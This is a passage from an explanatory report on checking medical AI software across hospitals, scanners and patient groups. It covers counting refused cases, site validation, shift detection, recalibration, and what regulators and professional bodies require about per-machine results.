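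Google has since moved from trials to licensing. In October 2024, it announced partnerships with the Thai company Perceptra and two Indian organisations, which aim to provide six million free screenings over ten years. About one million of these are planned for Thailand, according to The Nation's *Google, Perceptra offer AI-powered diabetic retinopathy screening* (2025). The partners still needed local regulatory approval. HLTH (2024) reports that Google was also working with Thailand's health ministry to bring the model into the national screening programme and public hospitals.

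Perceptra's AI is now entering Thailand's universal health coverage scheme, according to a company announcement published by the Thai news site bangkokbiznews (2026). This may not be the retinal software, since Perceptra was already an imaging company before it licensed Google's model. The Thai news site Sanook (2026) reports that in November 2026 the health ministry and the drug company Bayer announced a goal of using AI to screen four million people for retinal disease. It is unclear whether they will use Google's model.

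Google seems to have learned from the early trials. Its *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* advises developers to use training data that reflect the range of patients and data quality found in practice.

### Counting the refused cases

Developers can detect this kind of problem by tabulating exclusions by site, device and patient group, and by including rejected cases in the results. To see how much including rejected cases can matter, suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The software rejects the photographs of 200 people, including 20 with the disease. On the other 800, it performs as it did in the Thai trial, detecting 73 of the 80 with the disease and wrongly flagging 33 of the 720 without it.

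A report that leaves out the refused patients would give a sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 95%. If the clinic refers all 200 to a specialist, it sends 213 of the 900 people without the disease for another appointment, which lowers the specificity to 76%. The sensitivity depends on how many of the refused patients go. If they all do, the clinic finds 93 of the 100 people with the disease. If half of them go, it finds about 83, and if none do, it finds 73. (This assumes that everyone the software flags attends.)

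The same software can also perform very differently at two clinics if their refusal rates differ. If its specificity on accepted photographs is the same at both, a clinic with 8% refusals would refer about 12% of people without the disease, while one with 39% refusals would refer about 42%. Neither an average across both clinics nor a table of only the accepted photographs would show this difference.

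The breakdown by patient group matters because refusals may not be spread evenly. Cataracts and small pupils make retinal photographs dim or blurred, and both are more common in older people, who have often had diabetes for longer. The disease might therefore be more common among refused patients than the 10% assumed here. A specialist could examine a sample of these patients to find out.

For trackers, the table should separate days with no data from days with too little. It should also count people as well as days, because a count of days alone doesn't show how many people a rule excludes entirely. In Baroudi and colleagues' study, the strictest rule removed 10 of the 49 caregivers of children with cancer from the step-count analysis.

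## Checks a developer can run, and what to do when one fails

Developers can count discarded cases before training a model, using records they already have. Other checks require a finished model, data from several hospitals, or months of local outcomes, so it makes sense to run each check as soon as the necessary model or data is available.

### Before training

| Check | Data needed | Question | False reassurance |
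|---|---|---|---|
| Count of patients and outcomes by site and device | Records that name the device | Could the device become a shortcut, and does any device have too few cases? | One device name can cover several software versions |
| Count of exclusions by site, device and patient group | Records of refused and discarded cases | Whom do the quality rules remove? | The count omits people whom nobody measured |
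| Comparison of a sensor with a reference method | Two readings per patient | Does the sensor err more in some groups? | Doctors may have chosen who got the reference test |

A simple count can reveal a lot. Suppose a developer has 2,000 scans from three makes of scanner.

| Make | Patients | With the disease | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| B | 900 | 45 | 5% |
| C | 100 | 5 | 5% |

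Make A produced 75% of the scans of diseased patients but only 47% of the others. A model that used only whether a scan came from make A would have an AUC of 0.64, which is 0.5 plus half the difference between those two shares. If the finished model has an AUC of 0.70, it may have learned very little about the disease. Make C has only five cases, which is too few to tell whether the model works on that scanner, because one more or one fewer detection changes the sensitivity by 20 percentage points.

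### During development

| Check | Data needed | Question | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source prediction | Images or records labelled by site | Do the data contain a site signature? | A weak classifier can miss one |
| Matched test set | Patient and process variables | Does the model rely on those variables? | Nobody can match on unrecorded variables |
| Prediction error analysis | Known outcomes and a range of plausible measurement differences | How much harm would another measuring method do? | The assumed range may be too narrow |
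| Paired scans or readings | Two measurements of each patient | What does the device change by itself? | Shortcuts stay hidden, because every patient goes through both devices |
| Leave-one-site-out validation | Outcomes from several sites | How much does performance vary between places? | A new site may use a device that none of the others had |

In leave-one-site-out validation, a developer with data from ten hospitals trains ten models, each on nine of the hospitals, and tests each model on the remaining one. This gives ten AUCs, ten calibration slopes and ten ratios of actual to predicted cases. The developer then trains the final model on all ten hospitals. Van Calster and colleagues recommend this procedure, also called internal–external cross-validation, to measure how much performance varies.

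In each round, the developer has to repeat every step that learns from data, including choosing the predictors and filling in missing values. Otherwise, data from the left-out hospital will already have influenced the model. If scanners are the main worry, the developer can leave out one make at a time instead of one hospital.

### Why the interval for a new hospital matters more than the average

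The average of the ten AUCs is the wrong summary for a hospital deciding whether to install the model. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues (2022) show why in *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19*. They tested eight finished models on 46,914 hospital patients in 18 countries. They did not retrain the models with one site left out, but the same pooling method works for results from either approach.

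One of the eight, the Wang clinical model, is the COVID-19 model mentioned earlier whose performance varied so widely. It comes from Wuhan and predicts death in hospital from age and any history of high blood pressure or heart disease. Its developers reported an AUC of 0.88, and 0.83 in their own validation data. De Jong, Rousset and colleagues could test it in 24 groups of patients, each from one hospital, cohort or country. They calculated the AUC in each group and pooled the results with a random-effects model, which assumes that every place has its own true AUC and that these values scatter around an average. (The calculation uses ln(AUC/(1 − AUC)), whose values follow a bell curve more closely.) The random-effects model estimates the average, the average's standard error (SE) and the standard deviation of the true values between places, τ. Two intervals follow from these:

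confidence interval = average ± t × SE

prediction interval = average ± t × √(τ² + SE²)

The multiplier t is close to 2 when there are many places and larger when there are few. The confidence interval shows how precisely the study estimated the average AUC, while the prediction interval shows where the AUC at one more place is likely to fall.

For the Wang model, the average AUC was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.73 to 0.80 and a 95% prediction interval of 0.63 to 0.87. These figures imply a standard error of about 0.095 and a between-group standard deviation (τ) of about 0.32 on the transformed scale. With four times as many groups and the same τ, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.75 to 0.79, but the prediction interval would still run from about 0.64 to 0.86, so the AUC at a new hospital would be almost as hard to predict as before. The same estimates imply that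 about one new hospital in seven would have an AUC below 0.70.

Calibration varied even more. The ratio of actual to predicted deaths averaged 0.65, and it would fall between 0.8 and 1.25 in only about a quarter of new places. The researchers had to reconstruct the Wang model's baseline risk from a published chart, which may have affected the average, but they used the same reconstruction everywhere, so it can't explain the variation between places.

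Another of the eight models, by Xie and colleagues, had an average ratio of actual to predicted deaths of 0.96, close to the ideal of 1, but its prediction interval ran from 0.21 to 4.28. The model predicted far too many deaths in some places and far too few in others, and the average hid these errors because they cancelled out. The British 4C Mortality Score had an average AUC of 0.80, only slightly better than the Wang model's, but its prediction interval started at 0.72 instead of 0.63. A cautious hospital should care more about that lower end than about the average, although the researchers could test the 4C score in only six groups.

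Prediction intervals also have weaknesses. Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a validation study needs at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. Only 8 of the 27 groups in the COVID-19 study had at least 100 deaths, and one had only two deaths. With few sites, τ is hard to estimate, and t rises to 3.2 for five sites, so the interval can become too wide to be useful. The interval also covers only places like the ones in the study, so if all ten of a developer's hospitals use scanners from make A, even a narrow interval is no evidence about make B.

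### Before a new site goes live

| Check | Data needed | Question | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison of codes, units and typical values | Local inputs | Does each input have the meaning the model assumes? | Two methods can agree on average and differ for some patients |
| Input-shift test | Old and new inputs | Have the inputs changed? | A small sample can miss a real change |
| Shift identification | Old and new inputs, with the model's scores | Has the disease become more common, or have the images changed? | A new patient group can look like a new scanner |
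| Silent run, with results for each device | Local scores and outcomes | Do the ranking, risks and flags hold up? | A rare disease yields too few cases |

In a silent run, the software scores real patients but doctors don't see the results. *All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) recommends a silent run before every deployment, after a test on the hospital's past records. Outcomes can take months to arrive, but the first three checks don't need them, so a hospital can run those within days.

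Developers have two main tests for a change in inputs. A classifier two-sample test is source prediction with "old" and "new" in place of the hospitals' names. Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, describe three steps:

1. Collect images from the data used to validate the model and from the new setting, and split each set into a training part and a test part.
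2. Train a network on the training parts to tell old images from new ones.
3. Run it on the test parts. If it does better than guessing, the images have changed.

With 500 old and 500 new test images, a network that is only guessing gets about 500 right and has less than a 5% chance of getting 527 or more. An accuracy of 52.7% is therefore enough to set off an alarm. With 50 of each, the network would have to get 59 out of 100 right.

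Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares the images directly. A network condenses each image to a list of numbers, and a formula turns the distance between any two lists into a similarity between 0 and 1. Then

MMD² = average similarity among old images + average similarity among new images − 2 × average similarity between old and new

If the three averages are 0.60, 0.62 and 0.55, the result is 0.12, whereas it would be about zero if the two sets came from the same source. To find out whether chance could produce 0.12, the developer shuffles the labels "old" and "new" 999 times and recalculates the result each time. If three of the shuffles give 0.12 or more, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.004.

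A simpler alternative uses only the model's scores. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test finds the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of the old and new scores, and it requires no training on images from the new site.

### How many images the tests need

Koch and colleagues tried these methods on 130,486 retinal photographs from California. In one experiment, the new setting had only photographs of the lowest acceptable quality, while the old one had the full range. The table shows how often each test detected this difference when trained on 1,000 images from each setting.

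| Test images from each setting | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier test, full resolution | 47% | 81% | 96% | 100% |
| Classifier test, low resolution | 23% | 45% | 66% | 98% |
| MMD, low resolution | 12% | 15% | 15% | 42% |

MMD needed too much memory to run at full resolution. False alarms stayed near the intended 5%. Photographs too poor to grade were much easier to detect, with 100 training and 50 test images from each setting. A change to female patients only was much harder to detect, and the classifier test needed 30,000 training images to catch it 79% of the time.

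MMD may have performed poorly for Koch and colleagues because they trained the similarity formula itself. Roschewitz and colleagues kept the formula fixed and took their features from networks trained without diagnoses, and MMD then detected most scanner changes. One of the best of these networks was trained only on everyday photographs, so a hospital may not need a specialised one.

The tests also work on hospital records, but less predictably. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, applied MMD to the output of a model that predicts deaths at seven Toronto hospitals. It detected changes in how many D-dimer and BNP tests, which help diagnose blood clots and heart failure, one hospital ran. It did not detect a switch at two other hospitals to a more sensitive test for troponin, a marker of heart damage. The switch may have had little effect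 on the predictions, or the monitor may have missed the effect. Asking the laboratory is a better way to find out about new laboratory methods.

### Alarms without harm

As with site signatures, a change that a test can detect may do no harm. In Koch and colleagues' data, the classifier test detected the lower-quality photographs every time with 500 test images. Their grading model's sensitivity for disease that needed a referral was nearly the same on those photographs (66%) as on the best ones (67%), but its accuracy across all five grades of disease fell from 89% to 84%. Whether the change did harm therefore depends on what the clinic uses the grades for.

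In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) altered chest X-rays in 30 ways, for example by blurring or darkening them, and ran two public classifiers on the altered images. A monitor that compared the classifiers' internal features raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that compared their outputs did so in 52%.

The researchers then changed the internal features only in directions that the networks' final layer ignores, which left every output the same to 13 decimal places. The feature monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. For the altered X-rays, too, typically about 87% of the change in features had no effect on the outputs.

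Neither monitor was better on every measure. The average movement in predicted probabilities best predicted how much the Brier score would worsen, but for a fall in AUC it did worse than assuming an average amount of harm. The feature monitor predicted the fall in AUC better. The alterations were artificial and both classifiers were mediocre, with AUCs of 0.73 and 0.71, although two stronger networks gave the same result when only the ignored features were altered. It seems sensible to run both monitors and to treat an alarm as a reason to collect outcomes, not as proof that the model has failed.

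Monitoring only accuracy, by contrast, can miss changes in the inputs. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* reports that performance was a poor proxy for such changes in X-rays from the period when COVID-19 emerged.

### A new device or different patients?

Once a developer confirms that an alarm is real, the response depends on what changed. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019) has useful terms for these changes. In an acquisition shift, a different scanner or different settings produce a different image of the same anatomy. In a prevalence shift, the disease becomes more or less common. In a population shift, the characteristics of the patients change.

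The shift-identification method described earlier for mammograms adjusts the reference images for prevalence and checks whether a difference remains. If the adjustment removes the difference in scores but not in image features, the method classifies the shift as a mixture of changes. In tests on X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, it correctly identified 85% of prevalence shifts with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified 89% of scanner or site changes with about 500 images (250 examinations in mammography), and 85% of mixtures with 1,000 images.

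The method can't distinguish an acquisition shift from a population shift, because both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding recorded details such as age and sex. The prevalence estimate is another weak point, because it comes from the model's own scores. If a scanner raises every score, disease could appear more common than it is.

### An invented hospital with a new scanner

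Suppose software flags pneumonia on chest X-rays. At its original hospital, 10% of patients have pneumonia, and the software has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, so it flags 170 of every 1,000 patients. A second hospital then installs it. This hospital has two X-ray machines, one identical to the original hospital's and one new model. In a silent run there, the software flags 243 of every 1,000 patients. The developers run three checks.

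| | Familiar machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| **Count by device** | | |
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average age | 64 | 64 |
| From the emergency department | 40% | 41% |
| Flagged | 170 | 316 |
| **Shift identification** | | |
| Images differ after allowing for prevalence | No | Yes |
| **Comparison with outcomes** | | |
| With pneumonia | 100 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 93 |
| False alarms | 90 | 223 |
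| AUC | 0.93 | 0.93 |

The count shows that all the extra flags come from the new machine. But staff might be sending sicker patients there for reasons nobody records, and if 31% of its patients had pneumonia, the software would flag 316 of them without any fault. Shift identification rules out prevalence as the only cause, though it can't show whether the changed images do any harm. The outcomes show that pneumonia is equally common on both machines and that the software still ranks patients equally well. The remaining explanation is that the new machine raises everyone's score. (With 100 cases per machine, a difference in AUC of less than about 0.05 could still escape notice.)

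The remedy is to raise the threshold for the new machine alone. If the hospital raised it for both machines until total flags returned to 170 per 1,000, sensitivity would be about 69% on the familiar machine and 86% on the new one. If the cause had instead been a rise in pneumonia prevalence to 31%, raising the threshold until flags returned to that rate would have cut sensitivity from 80% to about 51%.

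### Once the software is in use

| Check | Data needed | Question | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control chart of flags and inputs for each device | A steady stream of patients | Has something changed? | Two changes can cancel out |
| Upgrade log and pixel fingerprint | Software versions and images | Have the settings changed? | Staff may not log every change |
| Repeated comparison with outcomes | Outcomes as they arrive | Is the model still accurate? | Doctors' responses to the model can alter the outcomes |

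Flag rates vary from week to week by chance, so hospitals need a rule for when to investigate a change. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* recommends control charts, which factories have long used. Staff plot a figure over time and investigate when it crosses a set limit. If the software normally flags 17% of 500 patients a week, limits three standard deviations from the average would be 12% and 22%. Chance alone would cross them about once in seven years. By contrast, a weekly test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run on each of ten machines, would raise about 26 false alarms a year, and staff would soon ignore them.

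The chart should include calibration as well as the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues describe models for kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals. The models' AUCs stayed around 0.75 for almost a decade, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk as the condition became rarer.

### Choosing a response

| Finding | Response | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Good ranking, wrong risks | Recalibrate | Local outcomes |
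| Good ranking, too many or too few flags on one device | Set a threshold for that device | Outcomes from that device |
| Poor ranking | Retrain | Local outcomes and access to the model |
| Poor ranking on one device only | Restrict the software to tested devices | A way to keep other images out |
| Poor results without a known cause or a quick remedy | Withdraw | Another way to do the job |

Recalibration usually means fitting two numbers to local outcomes:

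new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds

Suppose a hospital finds that a is −1 and b is 0.5, the average slope that de Jong, Rousset and colleagues found for the Wang model. A predicted risk of 90% then becomes 52%, a risk of 50% becomes 27%, and a risk of 5% becomes 8%. The order of the patients stays the same, so recalibration can't improve the AUC. Roschewitz and colleagues warn that a correction designed for a change in prevalence may drastically worsen calibration if the scanner caused the miscalibration.

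*Machine learning generalizability across healthcare settings* (Yang, Soltan and Clifton, 2022) compared three ways to adopt a ready-made model. The researchers trained neural networks to recognise COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs at four English hospital groups, then tested each network at the other three. They used the network unchanged, chose a new threshold on local data to reach a sensitivity of 85%, or fine-tuned the network by continuing its training on local patients. The table gives the average for the three imported networks at each hospital group.

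| | Oxford | Portsmouth | Birmingham | Bedfordshire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sensitivity** | | | | |
| As it was | 76% | 67% | 71% | 86% |
| Local threshold | 80% | 79% | 88% | 86% |
| Fine-tuned | 81% | 80% | 86% | 86% |
| **AUC** | | | | |
| As it was, or with a local threshold | 0.866 | 0.869 | 0.860 | 0.915 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.873 | 0.889 | 0.870 | 0.925 |
| Trained locally from scratch | 0.878 | 0.902 | 0.893 | 0.902 |

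A new threshold recovered most of the lost sensitivity and required no access to the inside of the model. Fine-tuning also raised the AUC, but only by 0.01 or 0.02, and the hospital needed the model's internal weights. Both methods require local patients with known diagnoses, so at the start of an epidemic a hospital could only use the model as it was. (The Bedfordshire figures come from just 29 cases.)

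With every method, more than 95.9% of the patients whom the models cleared did not have COVID-19. The researchers stress that the methods could therefore rule out the disease with high confidence, but the result is less impressive than it sounds because 95.6% of all patients in the Birmingham test set did not have it.

The experiment may also understate the harm from different laboratory methods. Each hospital group rescaled its own measurements to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If one laboratory's creatinine results were all 10% too high, this step would have removed the error before the model received them.

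Retraining a model is riskier than changing its threshold. Subasri and colleagues updated their Toronto model whenever their monitor detected a shift, and found that training it for too long made it forget earlier patterns and overfit. They report that updating raised the AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic compared with not updating. This is hard to believe, because even if the old model had been no better than guessing (an AUC of 0.5), the new one would have needed an AUC of 0.94. Their finding that updates triggered by a shift worked better than updates at fixed intervals is more plausible, but it needs confirming elsewhere. If each device has been used on patients both with and without the disease, harmonising the data may make retraining unnecessary.

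When one device fails a check and the others pass, the safest response is to restrict the software to the devices that passed, since this requires no new model. Withdrawing the software is the last resort. *Automated Interpretation of Lung Sounds by Deep Learning in Children With Asthma*, a review of software that interprets lung sounds, mentions a widely used sepsis alert that had to be switched off during the COVID-19 pandemic because the patient population had changed.

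### Does a model need to work anywhere else?

If every hospital has to test and adjust a model anyway, there may be little point in asking whether it works everywhere. Futoma, Simons and colleagues (2020) argue this in *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning*, using an imaginary example. A large hospital builds a model that predicts a contagious bowel infection, and a study of new patients shows that it helps to prevent outbreaks. The model fails at a rural hospital because only the large hospital has a programme to control antibiotic use, but the large hospital has no reason to stop using the model. Futoma and colleagues argue that demanding universal models often leads to software that is mediocre everywhere, and that local habits are often highly predictive. They still hold that a model must keep working on new patients at its own hospital, and that its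 users should understand why it works.

Youssef and colleagues go further and suggest that external validation may be unnecessary if hospitals test a model locally and keep testing it. They would find it surprising if a model for predicting readmissions worked equally well in Palo Alto, Durham and Mumbai. Their main example is Epic's first sepsis model. The company reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83 at three health systems, but later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. However, three health systems are too few for broad validation, and a test at thirty might have exposed the problem before hundreds of hospitals installed the model.

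The evidence that general models sacrifice local performance is mixed. In Toronto, training on all seven hospitals raised the AUC by about 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals. Training only on community hospitals raised it by 0.05 at those hospitals, but the difference between the two gains is well within the uncertainty. Yang and colleagues' network trained on all four hospital groups did slightly worse at three of the groups than imported single-hospital networks. However, they rescaled its training data as one pool and each test set separately, which may have put it at a disadvantage. Epic's second sepsis model ranked patients about equally well at three hospitals that had not adjusted it and at four health systems that had.

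Futoma and colleagues are right that a large hospital can rely on its own results, as long as its patients, practices and equipment stay the same. Their argument is weaker when the equipment changes. The hip fracture model in New York performed respectably on new patients from its own hospitals, but its predictions depended on the scanner and other clues from the process of care. It would have passed a local test, and it could have failed as soon as the emergency department bought a new scanner. Futoma and colleagues accept that only data from several centres can show whether a model works at a new one.

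Small hospitals have another reason to want broad validation. If one tested the Wang model on 200 patients, 25 of whom died, the 95% margin of error for the AUC would be about ±0.11. The prediction interval from the 24 earlier groups is about as narrow, so the hospital would learn little more from its own test than it could have learned beforehand from other hospitals' data.

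## What regulators and professional bodies require

A small hospital that relies on other hospitals' results needs to know which machines produced them. As of December 2026, none of the main texts on medical AI contains a binding requirement for manufacturers to report results separately for each machine.

### The FDA's draft guidance

In the United States, most manufacturers of diagnostic software must show the FDA that a new product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. In 2026 the agency refused a petition to exempt some radiology detection software from this review, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals.

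The most detailed text on devices and sites is the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft published in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers submit:

- the names of the sites that supplied data, and the period the data cover
- the equipment and conditions of acquisition, including imaging and reconstruction protocols
- a justification for any exclusions and for how they handled missing data
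- test results broken down by patient group, site and equipment ("camera brand" is the example given)

Test data should generally come from sites that supplied no development data. The labelling, which hospitals can read, should report performance by site and equipment. If the software needs images from another machine, the labelling should list the compatible machines or their specifications, along with acceptable acquisition protocols.

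One of the FDA's reasons is the risk that models will learn shortcuts like those in the X-ray studies. Its examples include a ruler that appears in photographs of melanomas.

A manufacturer could still follow these recommendations and miss a problem. The FDA suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate, but three distant hospitals can own the same make of scanner. Unless the manufacturer makes a specific claim about a subgroup, the draft recommends only "reasonable numbers" of patients in it, which need not be enough for a statistically conclusive result. The 35 cancers on the Swiss Philips machine might well count as a reasonable number, yet they left the software's sensitivity on that machine very uncertain.

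Requirements for monitoring a product after it goes on sale are weaker. Manufacturers must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions, but the FDA generally doesn't require a performance monitoring plan for products cleared as substantially equivalent. It can require one for new types of device and for those that need full approval. A scanner upgrade after clearance, like the one in Scotland, could therefore go unnoticed unless the manufacturer or hospital chose to look for it.

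The draft is not binding, and a final version would also contain only recommendations. Finishing it was a second-tier priority for the FDA in fiscal 2026. The agency moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which ends in September 2027, as Taylor reports. Michelle Tarver, who heads the FDA's device centre, has said the centre plans to issue the final version, according to MedTech Dive.

The FDA has already finished a related document, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). Such a plan lets a manufacturer get authorisation in advance for specified changes to its software. It could cover retraining on images from a new scanner, which would give the manufacturer one less reason to leave a known problem uncorrected. In a discussion paper on generative AI devices (2026), the FDA asks for comments on testing and monitoring but sets no requirements.

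### International principles and the EU AI Act

Regulators in the US, Canada and the UK published ten principles of good machine learning practice for medical devices in 2021, and the International Medical Device Regulators Forum issued its own version in January 2025. Under the 2021 principles, training and test data should represent the intended "measurement inputs" as well as the patients. Developers should keep the two datasets independent, taking into account the site and how the data were acquired, and should tell users how the model performs in appropriate subgroups. The principles are not binding, and they don't list scanner make as a subgroup.

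The European Union's AI Act is legally binding, and Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as that purpose requires. High-risk systems include AI medical devices that need an independent conformity assessment, as most diagnostic software does.

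Article 10 of the EU AI Act requires the data used to develop a high-risk AI system to take into account the setting where the system will be used, as far as its intended purpose requires. That setting plausibly includes a hospital's machines, though the article doesn't mention them. The article also doesn't require separate results for each type of machine, so a provider might comply by showing that enough training images came from Philips machines, without reporting how well the software worked on them.

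Article 13 comes closer by requiring instructions for use to state the system's accuracy and any known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect it. A manufacturer that knew its software gave low scores to Philips images would presumably have to disclose this. One that had never checked could claim ignorance, although a regulator might reply that the problem was foreseeable.

These obligations do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act, adopted in 2024, originally set their start date as 2 August 2027. Amendments the European Commission proposed in November 2025 move this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. Until then, manufacturers must follow the EU's medical device rules, which require evidence of safety and performance but contain no specific rules on training data.

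### A practice parameter for radiology departments

The *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, written by the American College of Radiology (ACR) and the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM), is aimed mainly at people who use AI software. The ACR's council approved it on 5 May 2026, according to Soliman, and it took effect on 1 October.

Before a department starts using a product, local experts should test it on local data against criteria agreed beforehand. These criteria should suit the relevant patients and exam subgroups. Doctors should understand how image quality, protocol and machine manufacturer can affect the results. The department should keep an inventory that records each product's version, local test results and later monitoring data.

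A department could treat each machine as an exam subgroup, but the College doesn't tell it to. The College recommends that AI manufacturers notify customers before releasing a new version of a model, but doesn't recommend the same for scanner upgrades. The parameter also excludes AI that operates only on the scanner, such as software that reconstructs CT images. That software can change the images a diagnostic product receives, so a department could follow the parameter and still not record the change.

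In its announcement, the American College of Radiology says the parameter guides departments to "define stop rules", meaning conditions for switching a product off. The parameter itself does not contain that phrase. It recommends monitoring and makes a governance group responsible for "sunsetting" products as necessary, but it gives no figure at which a department should stop using a product, so each department has to choose its own limit.

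The parameter isn't legally binding either, and the College states that nobody should use it to establish a legal standard of care. Courts can still consider such documents. The Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat an earlier College standard as a national rule on who may perform a procedure, but a concurring opinion in an Arizona case called published guidelines useful in determining a doctor's duty.

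Departments that follow these practices can apply for a voluntary designation called ARCH-AI. Formal accreditation may follow. A 2025 paper cited in AuntMinnie's *SIIM* predicted that the College's council would approve it in spring 2027.

The College also runs a registry, Assess-AI, which compares the software's output with labels that a language model extracts from radiologists' reports. It collects details of each examination and lets participants compare their results with national figures. Its listed uses include measuring breast density but not detecting breast cancer. Soliman argues that this kind of monitoring can show that performance has changed but not whether scanner settings caused the change.

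### Standards for published studies

TRIPOD-Cluster is a 19-item checklist for studies of prediction models that use data from several clusters (hospitals, practices or earlier studies). It covers how a model's performance differs between clusters. Debray and colleagues point out that researchers who combine several multicentre studies often treat each study as a single data set, even though accuracy may vary between its centres. They recommend that researchers submit a completed checklist with their article.

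The clusters are usually places or studies, so reporting under TRIPOD-Cluster shows a difference between machines only if the machines are in different places. In St. Gallen, each screening site used one machine at a time, so results by site would probably have shown the low Philips scores. In Scotland, results by site could have missed the upgrade, because the same machines produced images before and after it.

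TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024, is the general checklist for prediction models, including those based on machine learning. Under this checklist, researchers should give the number and location of the centres, explain how they measured each predictor, and report performance for key subgroups, such as sociodemographic groups. They should report differences between clusters if they looked for them, so a study that didn't look can still complete the checklist.

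The STANDING Together recommendations, from 2024, concern bias in health data sets. People who compile data sets should document where the data came from and which groups are missing, and people who use them should check how well their models perform for groups at risk of harm. These are groups of patients, so a developer could follow the recommendations without reporting results separately for each measuring device.

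All three standards are voluntary, though a journal can require a checklist for publication. They also apply only to published studies.

### What manufacturers disclose

As the first section noted, public summaries gave the study sites for only 18.4% of 691 FDA-cleared devices. That count stops in 2023, so it can't reflect any effect of the 2025 draft. It also doesn't cover scanners. The review of products sold in Europe did, and it found that most of the newer studies did not report data from more than one manufacturer.

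The FDA's draft may not do much to improve the public summaries. Its list of what they should contain includes the size and source of the data sets and the patients' demographics, but not the acquisition equipment. Results by equipment would go into the labelling, which a hospital that had bought the product could read, and into the confidential submission. A researcher reviewing the public summaries might still find nothing about scanners. The FDA also suggests a model card, a short standard description of the model, but doesn't require one.

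### Would the mammography problems have come to light?

The table shows what each text would have required of someone testing breast-screening software.

| Text | Intended for | Status in December 2026 | Separate results for each machine? |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA draft guidance | Manufacturers | Draft, not binding | By equipment, possibly only by brand |
| Good machine learning practice | Manufacturers | Not binding | Not specified |
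| EU AI Act, Article 10 | Providers | Law, but not yet applied to medical devices | No |
| ACR-SIIM practice parameter | Radiology departments | In effect, not binding | Only if the department chooses |
| TRIPOD-Cluster | Researchers | Voluntary | By site |
| TRIPOD+AI | Researchers | Voluntary | No |
| STANDING Together | Compilers and users of data sets | Voluntary | No |

The FDA's draft comes closest. A manufacturer that followed it and had Philips images in its test data would have reported the results for those images separately, which could have warned the Swiss programme. But breaking results down only by brand would have missed both the gap between two Hologic models in Google's British test and the Scottish upgrade, which changed the software on a single model.

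Requiring full accuracy results for every version would mean collecting data on many cancers. If the true sensitivity is 80%, a manufacturer needs about 62 cancers to estimate it to within ten percentage points. The seven models in the UK audit each had at least two software versions. That makes at least 14 combinations, which would require about 870 cancers.

Reporting the share of women flagged on each combination would be much easier, because it requires no diagnoses. With 250 women per machine, the Swiss gap between Philips and Siemens would be clear. An 80% chance of detecting the smaller gap between the two Hologic models in Britain would require about 600 women per model. These shares can't be used to determine whether the software misses more cancers on one machine, and a difference might come from the women rather than the machine. But a hospital could use them to decide which machines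 to investigate before relying on a single threshold.
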